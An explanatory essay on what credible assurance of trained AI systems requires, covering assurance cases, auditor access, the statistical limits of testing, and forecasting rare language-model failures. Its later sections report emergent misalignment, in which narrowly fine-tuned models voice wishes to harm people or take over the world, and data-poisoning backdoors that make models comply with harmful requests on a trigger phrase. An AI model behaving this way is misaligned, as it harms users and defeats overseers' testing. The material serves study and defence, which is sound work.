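# What credible assurance of a trained AI system requires: training data, stress behaviour and failure modes

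## What is credible assurance, and why is it harder for a trained system?

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, based on evidence that other people can examine. The practice developed in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a failure can kill and regulators want reasons to believe in a design before the public depends on it. Trained AI systems are now entering the same fields. A trained system is software that gets its behaviour from data. For example, a network that finds tumours learned from medical scans, and a large language model, which produces text and can operate other software, learned mostly from text. Nobody wrote the rules by which either one works. Most of the difficulty arises because assurance methods were developed for systems whose rules people had written.

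Definitions of assurance vary slightly by field. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses the term for all the activities and documents that justify accepting the risks. Both definitions allow some risk to remain. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, also distinguishes assurance from a guarantee. How much assurance a system needs depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how many copies will run, and for how long.

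People can trust a system without any such grounds. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK nuclear regulator, warns that fluent text leads users to credit a language model with understanding it lacks, and then use it for jobs that nobody has assured it for. Kapusta and colleagues therefore distinguish "assurance" from "assured". Assurance is the grounds for confidence, while a system is assured only when its stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the case for it.

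A test score falls short in a different way, because it measures the model only on the test cases. If a model reads 94 per cent of a set of chest X-rays correctly, someone still has to give reasons to believe it will do as well on the patients of a particular hospital. A score can also make a model look better than it is. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

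Records showing that a developer followed a standard also have some value as evidence. British nuclear practice asks for evidence of good production alongside an independent assessment of the finished system. But Adelard expects compliance to be weaker evidence for most machine-learning components. Development standards rely on each phase to catch faults from the previous one, and training has few points at which anyone could catch them.

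### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case is the usual way to set out the grounds for assurance. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Fair by design* (2024) notes that an assurance case is one of several ways to give assurance. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its three ingredients. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments, and the argument connects the two, usually through layers of smaller claims.

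A runway system gives a concrete case. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, work through a hypothetical aircraft with cameras on its nose and wings. After touchdown, neural networks estimate from the images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and the autopilot steers accordingly. An invented fragment of a case for such a system might run:

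- Claim: in daylight, on dry runways, the distance estimates are accurate enough for the autopilot to keep the aircraft on the runway.
- Argument: the autopilot tolerates errors up to a known size, and the test images resemble the runways this aircraft will use, so errors in service should stay as small as errors in the test.
- Evidence: measured errors on images that the developers kept out of training, with the airport, date and weather of each.

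The claim depends most on the middle line, which is also the easiest to leave out. If the test images all came from three airports in California and the aircraft flies to Norway, the measurements are still correct but no longer support the claim. This is why the international standard for assurance cases, which *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) summarises, requires the case to state its assumptions.

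A good assurance case also includes negative evidence. Dstl advises assessors to try to make the system misbehave, and to suspect that they have not looked hard enough if they find no such evidence.

### What "credible" adds

One party gives assurance to another, as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes. A developer's engineers may have excellent reasons for confidence, but those reasons do not help an airline or a regulator that cannot see them. Credible assurance is assurance that would persuade someone who does not take the developer's word. The assessor is the person or body that judges the evidence. The assessor may work inside or outside the developer, but usually has to be outside to persuade a sceptical audience.

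Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the fullest recent argument for having outsiders assess the most capable models. The company that decides when to release a model also judges whether it is safe enough to release, and the release decision puts pressure on the safety judgement. Publishing more does not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They therefore want independent auditors who see the confidential material and choose their own measures. They grade audits into four levels, from one where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. They say the lowest level is the peak of current practice and the upper two are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that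 assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for audits, but the conflict of interest they describe is real.

Independence is also not enough, because even an honest outsider can report little without adequate access to the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks, and often cannot verify the information they are given. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

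### How developers make a model, and who knows what

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. For the runway network, training can be a single process that uses images labelled with the correct distance and heading and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

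Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and it gains most of its general knowledge and skill. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the weights change so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The developer specifies what earns a high score but doesn't supply the right answer, and the model learns some way of getting a high score.

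After training, developers normally freeze the weights. The FAA distinguishes this "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Adelard considers assurance of learning AI infeasible in most cases, because it would require showing that every change the system might make to itself is safe. Most work on assurance therefore concerns frozen models. However, a developer can replace a frozen model with an updated one at any time, and evidence about the old model does not automatically apply to the new one.

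Knowledge of the finished system is split between its developer and its deployer. The developer has the data, the code, the training logs and the internal test results, and remembers what went wrong during development. But the developer of a general-purpose model mostly doesn't know how it will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, observe that such a model is a component for applications its maker has not seen, so whoever builds the application has to describe its surroundings and find the hazards. That is the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank. The deployer knows the operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs and conditions the system will meet and how often, but has usually had no part in the training. The assessor starts with neither kind of knowledge and depends on both parties for it. Brundage and colleagues therefore conclude that an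 audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model.

### A program that people wrote and a model that they trained

Engineers designing an altitude-hold mode for a conventional autopilot start with its environment, which includes the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways sensors fail. They write requirements, such as holding the altitude within a given range. They then look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command, and add safety requirements to deal with them. Next they write a specification of how the software will work, and then the code. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, requires traceability in both directions, so a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

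Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks that make conventional assurance credible. Developers check that the specification fully captures the requirements ("intent"), that the code matches the specification ("correctness"), and that any code no requirement called for, such as the unused parts of a software library, can't do harm ("innocuity"). The methods (code review, automated analysis of the code, and testing) are slow, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that came from a failure to verify the software against its safety requirements. The accidents came from flaws in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Conventional assurance can therefore go badly wrong too, but people know to look for the problem in the requirements.

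When the same checks are applied to the runway network, intent fails first because there is no complete specification. "Report the distance from the centre line" is a requirement, but no document defines what counts as the centre line in every possible image, with snow, glare, tyre marks and old paint. The developers collect examples instead, and Adelard concludes that the training data in effect becomes the specification. It adds that this is close to unavoidable. If engineers could specify the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI.

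Correctness is no easier to show. A reviewer can read the code that runs the network and the code that trained it, but the behaviour lies in the weights, and no requirement maps onto any particular weight. This also makes faults harder to repair. A programmer who finds a bug edits the faulty lines and can work out what else the edit affects, whereas retraining a network to fix its errors on one kind of image changes its behaviour on all images, possibly for the worse. Innocuity is also a problem, because there is no established way to identify the part of a network that serves no requirement and show that it is harmless.

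A trained network with frozen weights can always give the same output for the same input. Chatbots vary their answers largely because their makers choose to have the software pick at random among likely continuations. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the problem when it argues that trained networks break DO-178C's assumption of repeatable output. Adelard more accurately describes the failures of a trained component as systematic in principle, and says engineers treat them as random only because they cannot characterise the inputs that trigger them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* makes a stronger point when it argues that trained networks lack a chain from requirement to code. The FAA, in a research plan for air-traffic systems, likewise judged low-level traceability unworkable for many AI technologies.

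Some trained systems can still be assured at lower levels of risk. Aviation sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (none). According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have shown that machine learning can fit the conventional process up to level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. The standard methods are not enough for machine learning at levels A and B, and engineers disagree about whether to place a simpler guard around the AI component or try to understand the component itself.

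### What an assessor has to ask

The missing links in the chain show where an assessor of a trained system has to look instead.

A reviewer of a conventional program can inspect the decisions made in its design and code. Training takes the place of those decisions in a trained model, so the assessor must ask what stages the training had, what score it was meant to improve and what changed along the way. These details matter more than the details of how a compiler turns source code into a runnable program. Aviation Today (2021) quotes a joint report by the European aviation regulator and the avionics firm Daedalean as saying that the whole training process, including the specialised hardware, influences the output.

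If the data acts as the specification, somebody has to review it as one, checking where it came from, who labelled it and which conditions it leaves out. Anything missing from the data is also missing from the requirements, and the model may well learn unwanted patterns in the data as if they were required.

Code review also lets an engineer reason about inputs that nobody has tried. Without it, the assessor must rely on observed behaviour, and ordinary tests mostly sample ordinary conditions. The assessor therefore needs to know how the system behaves under stress, in conditions that are harder than normal use and chosen to find where it fails.

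Failure needs separate attention because conventional hazard analysis traces a fault in one part to its effect on the whole, and no one can do this reliably for a network. The assessor has to build the list of failure modes largely by observing what goes wrong, how badly, and whether a pilot or a doctor would notice in time. Adelard doubts that anyone can ever know such a list is complete.

All four questions depend on a fifth, which is what the assessor may see. Casper and colleagues distinguish these kinds of access:

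- Black-box access: the assessor can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access: the assessor also gets some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each output.
- White-box access: the assessor has the weights, the architecture and the internal activations (the intermediate values the network computes), and can fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access: the assessor gets the training data, code, logs, documents and staff, whatever access to the model itself comes with it.

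Black-box, grey-box and white-box access give an assessor progressively more access to the model, but outside-the-box access is a separate category. An assessor with all of a model's weights may know nothing about where its training data came from, and Casper and colleagues list the evaluation of data and training methods as possible only with outside-the-box access. Definitions also vary. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access includes the source code and the training procedure, but typically not the training data. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "white-box audit" whether anyone outside the developer has examined the training data, which stands in for the specification.

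## How much can testing alone prove?

Even when an assessor can do nothing else, they can usually test a system by sending it inputs and checking the outputs. Tests give direct evidence about behaviour, and simple statistics show the lowest failure rate that a given number of successful tests can support. A few hundred tests are enough for a tool that can safely be wrong once in a hundred cases, but an autopilot, or a chatbot that answers billions of questions, can require billions of tests, and other problems appear long before testers reach that number.

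### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and an assessor tests it on n inputs drawn at random from that same mix. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, this probability is tiny, and a run without failures is therefore evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

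(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, an assessor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To claim that the rate is below p, the assessor therefore needs about 3/p tests without a failure.

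| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

These figures apply only if no test fails. If one does, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/n, and the assessor needs nearly 60 per cent more tests to support the original claim.

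### The conditions behind the bound

The derivation raises 1 − p to the power n, which is valid only if each test is drawn independently from the inputs the system will meet and p stays the same throughout. Any of these conditions can fail for a trained system.

Passing many tests proves less when the tests are not independent. Suppose the developers of the runway system test it on 10,000 video frames from ten landings and find no errors. Frames from the same landing share the same airport, light and weather, so a network that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the rest. In the worst case, the developers have run only ten independent tests, which cannot rule out failure on about a quarter of landings. Tests of language models have the same weakness when developers generate thousands of prompts from a few templates.

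The tests also have to match the operational profile. A network might misread one night image in a hundred and never misread a daytime image. On a test set with 1 per cent night images, it fails once in 10,000 images. At an airport where 40 per cent of landings happen at night, the same network fails once in 250, forty times as often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The reliability of an operating system, for example, differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

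The developers of a narrow system can estimate its profile, for instance from flight schedules and weather records. A general-purpose language model has no single profile, because each customer uses it differently and people keep finding new uses for it. Some users also search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and then share them. A prompt that almost nobody typed last month can then become common, which raises the failure rate.

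A frozen model's probability of failure, p, stays the same until the developer updates the model, provided the inputs don't change. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even a small repair to a conventional program can introduce a new fault, and that testing can restore the lost confidence only if the repaired program runs for a long time without failing. Retraining a network changes more than most repairs do, so strictly speaking, the count of successful tests goes back to zero.

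The assessor must also be able to recognise a failure. This is easy when a network outputs a distance that someone can measure, and much harder when a chatbot gives medical advice. Developers often use a second model to mark the answers. If the marker misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles to about 6/n. If it misses one kind of failure every time, a run with no recorded failures gives no information about that kind.

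### Very high reliability

Engineers reached the limits of testing decades before anyone wanted to use neural networks in aircraft. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a critical system which only just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

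In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for reliability at this level. They considered a system that should have a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. With ten copies it would take about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such systems.

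They also examined a possible shortcut, which is to measure how fast a program improves as developers fix bugs and project the trend forward. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to about 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the program could then run between failures. After 130, the ratio had risen to 70.

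Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result concerns a program that has never failed. Suppose it has run for T hours without a failure, and the observer has no other reason to believe that it is reliable. Then the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

T / (T + t)

Setting t equal to T gives one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. To establish an even chance of it running perfectly for a billion hours, someone would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours. Unlike the 3/n bound, this calculation is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

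These results don't set a universal limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with proposing fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Testing is feasible in some of Butler and Finelli's own cases. If a system receives only one input a day, and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months.

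Language models are closer to these feasible cases than flight computers are. A developer running a thousand copies of a model, each answering one prompt per second, would finish three billion prompts in about five weeks. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article notes that when cheap computing makes very long tests possible, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides that an output is correct. Nobody could read three billion answers, and it is hard to believe that the prompts would be three billion independent samples of what users will ask.

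### How far driverless cars have come

Road deaths are a more familiar example. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering.com article about the report, the calculation started from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. Developers have now collected enough experience to compare with this prediction.

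Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent takes more driving than putting a ceiling on it. Researchers would need to observe about a hundred deaths, which at the human rate means nearly nine billion miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the driving required ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what it is meant to show. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars went on sale. At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles.

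The largest American fleet, Waymo's driverless taxis, has now covered about the 275 million miles in the easy version. Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It had reported 220.6 million by the end of March, so at that pace the cars probably passed 275 million in early July.

We can't conclude that Waymo has now passed the test, because the calculation requires a run without any deaths, and Waymo's main measure of severe crashes counts deaths and serious injuries together. Its percentages imply about three such crashes up to March, where human drivers would have had about fifty. If even one crash in the whole record killed someone, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

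The operational profile differs too. The figure of 1.09 deaths is a national average, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages because crash rates vary widely by location. The cities in its data have no significant snow, and its comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The system is also changing. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to start driverless service in four more cities, including Denver, where it snows, and had begun testing its software on a new model of car.

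The miles are much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.23 serious crashes per million miles, roughly twenty times the national death rate, so a few hundred million miles are enough for a meaningful comparison. Waymo itself calculated the figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and methods published in peer-reviewed journals. Most importantly for assurance, the cars collected this evidence while carrying passengers, so it does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about what anyone could show before release.

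### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Language models, too, are tested on far fewer prompts than they receive in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that is likely to comply when it should refuse on only one prompt in every 100 million. A test with a million prompts would most likely include none of these prompts, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. This is a tail risk, a risk of rare, severe failures that a test of ordinary size is unlikely to contain. The 3/n bound cannot rule out such failures, because after a million successful tests it still allows up to three failures per million, or 30,000 in ten billion prompts.

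*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure more than whether a model passes or fails each test. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refuses today may still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Prompts with higher probabilities are closer to failure, and the pattern among the highest probabilities in a test may show how high the probability will get in a much larger set of prompts.

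The method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability p. If the harmful answer is one specific text, the developer can calculate p directly from the model's output probabilities. Otherwise someone has to sample many answers to the same prompt, which costs far more.
2. Convert p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p, and the conversion spreads out the very small probabilities.
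3. Let S(t) be the fraction of prompts that score above t. Fit the straight line log S(t) = at + b to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line. In a deployment of n prompts, the worst should score about as high as the one-in-n prompt, so set S(t) to 1/n and solve for t, which gives t = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10^−4. On this scale, a straight line means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts, here by a third. The forecast probability is then about 0.002 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and about 0.017 for the one-in-100,000 prompt. A developer who had seen nothing worse than a one-in-10,000 chance of failure would learn that a hundred times as many prompts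 would probably include one that fails about once in sixty attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as historic floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line.

Jones and colleagues' main experiments used prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast behaviour in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent over all sizes. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead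 of the highest ten, was too low in 72 per cent. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, which they simulated by drawing repeatedly from a smaller pool. This chance could be high even when no single prompt was very dangerous.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" describes its deployments as at most a thousand times larger than its tests. The researchers expect the method to extend further, but they did not check a millionfold increase, such as from a thousand test prompts to a billion in use. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's own models.

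### Where the forecast falls short

Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one case they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, and the forecast was about sixty times too low. They picked this case to illustrate a large error, but it is still striking because the forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

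They break such errors into parts. One part is sampling noise, which with ten scores tends to make the forecast too high and may be why Jones and colleagues got more overestimates than underestimates. Another part comes from the shape of the tail. If the highest scores don't follow a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most worrying part arises when the small test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works well on the model, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss it, and the line will describe only the ordinary prompts. A better forecasting formula can't fix this, because when a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores.

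Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small set that represents the test and a large set that represents deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, measure the error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. After enough rounds, the model's worst failures should lie close to the line forecast from an ordinary test.

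A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of a failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method prevents this by passing on only the adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

They tried the method on a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Each test set had 44 prompts and usually contained none of the rare, highly effective attacks, while each deployment set had 891 prompts and usually contained at least one. On passwords not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank about eightfold. Training the model to leak less improved the forecast by a factor of less than 6, though it reduced the worst risk about as much as the method did. In a second experiment, a program learned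 to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance did equally well. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the method, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

These results are promising, but they come from small models, with at most 8 billion weights. For assurance, the main limitation is that training needs examples of the rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models on new passwords and prompts, but only of the kinds used in training. A kind of attack that nobody has thought of will be missing from both training and testing, and the forecast can be as wrong about it as before. This training also produces a new model, so test results from the old one no longer apply.

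### What has to carry the rest

The gap between what tests support and what a critical system needs can often be calculated by division. A million successful tests support a failure rate of at most three in a million. If the assessor wants to claim one in a hundred million, the tests fall short by a factor of 300, and the assessor must justify that factor some other way.

In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, confidence that testing cannot supply has to come from what the observer had reason to believe before testing began. In their example, the goal is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but only a thousand hours of testing are possible. The test adds so little that the observer essentially has to believe the system will meet the goal from the start. A belief that strong needs its own scientific grounds, and a good record with earlier products is rarely enough.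 By their formula, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the expected chance that it will succeed again is 11 in 12. Adding test results to such a record helps, but they found that the improvement would not be dramatic.

Engineers of conventional systems can also point to a simple, well-understood design, or to small changes from a proven older one. A trained network offers little of either, so confidence in it before testing has to come largely from how its developers trained it and on what data.

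## How does training shape behaviour that tests miss?

A model can learn its data correctly and be dangerous for exactly that reason. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, the test will then count the fault as accuracy. The best-known case comes from a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

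The project decided against the networks because a less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the hospital records, because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant for deciding which patients to admit, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

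Testing on patients kept out of training doesn't reveal the problem. The asthma patients in the test set also went to intensive care and survived, so a model scores better if it rates them as low risk. The records don't reveal it either. Caruana and colleagues later re-analysed a set of 14,199 patients with 46 recorded features each, and admission to intensive care was not one of the features. Someone had to know how the hospitals treated asthma to see what was wrong with the rule.

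The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get more aggressive treatment, and a network might learn to treat pregnancy as protective. So the project chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find and change its weight for asthma.

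When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model, the asthma pattern came back. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had not had a certain blood test, probably because doctors rarely order it for people who look healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, the model would lose this information, and tests on the old records would not have revealed the problem.

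When a model has 46 features, a doctor can look at a graph of each one. Nobody can do this for a language model, and its training data can affect its behaviour in much stranger ways.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

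The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards as interesting, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it is still remarkable for a model whose new training data was Python code.

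*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the misalignment disappeared when the requests for the same insecure code gave an educational reason for wanting it. A reviewer who checked only the code would see no difference between the two datasets. The usual explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones, and that acting like a malicious character is an easy way to fit examples in which the assistant gives harmful help without saying so. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the behaviour to internal features that correspond to such characters.

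The same paper extends the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. The subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is most likely to overlook, had a slightly stronger effect.

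Replications have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds for each (the starting numbers for the random choices in training). The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. One large model fine-tuned on secure code said it would "end the friendship", while the version fine-tuned on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Only two models were significantly worse after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Dickson (2025) found rates well under 1 per cent in open models.

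However, insecure code may be a weak trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a Qwen model with 32 billion weights showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42 per cent after training on medical data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also reports misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of unrelated prompts after narrow fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports material.

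The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, a developer could have stopped early, kept at least 90 per cent of the skill and avoided the effect. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining. That goes a little far, since they counted misalignment as avoided if about 720 completions showed no statistically significant difference. Still, two developers with identical data could evidently end up with different models because one trained for longer, so an assessor needs the training schedule as well as the dataset.

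### A few hundred corrupted documents

Bad material can get into training data deliberately as well as by accident, because developers collect most pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the text, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

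Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into each dataset, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

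Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss such a hidden behaviour, because the model writes normally without the trigger and its scores on standard benchmarks barely change. The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary prompts, but it doesn't apply to prompts from an attacker who knows the phrase.

Reading a sample of the data isn't much better. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text, or about one part in 620,000. If they were of average length, an assessor who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the assessor would have to read nearly two million. It's therefore more useful for the assessor to know where the text came from and who could have changed it.

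It is still unclear whether such an attack would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through the later stages of training, and they describe earlier evidence on this point as inconclusive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the hidden behaviour. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the 671 billion in the largest model Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

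### Traits that no reader could find in the data

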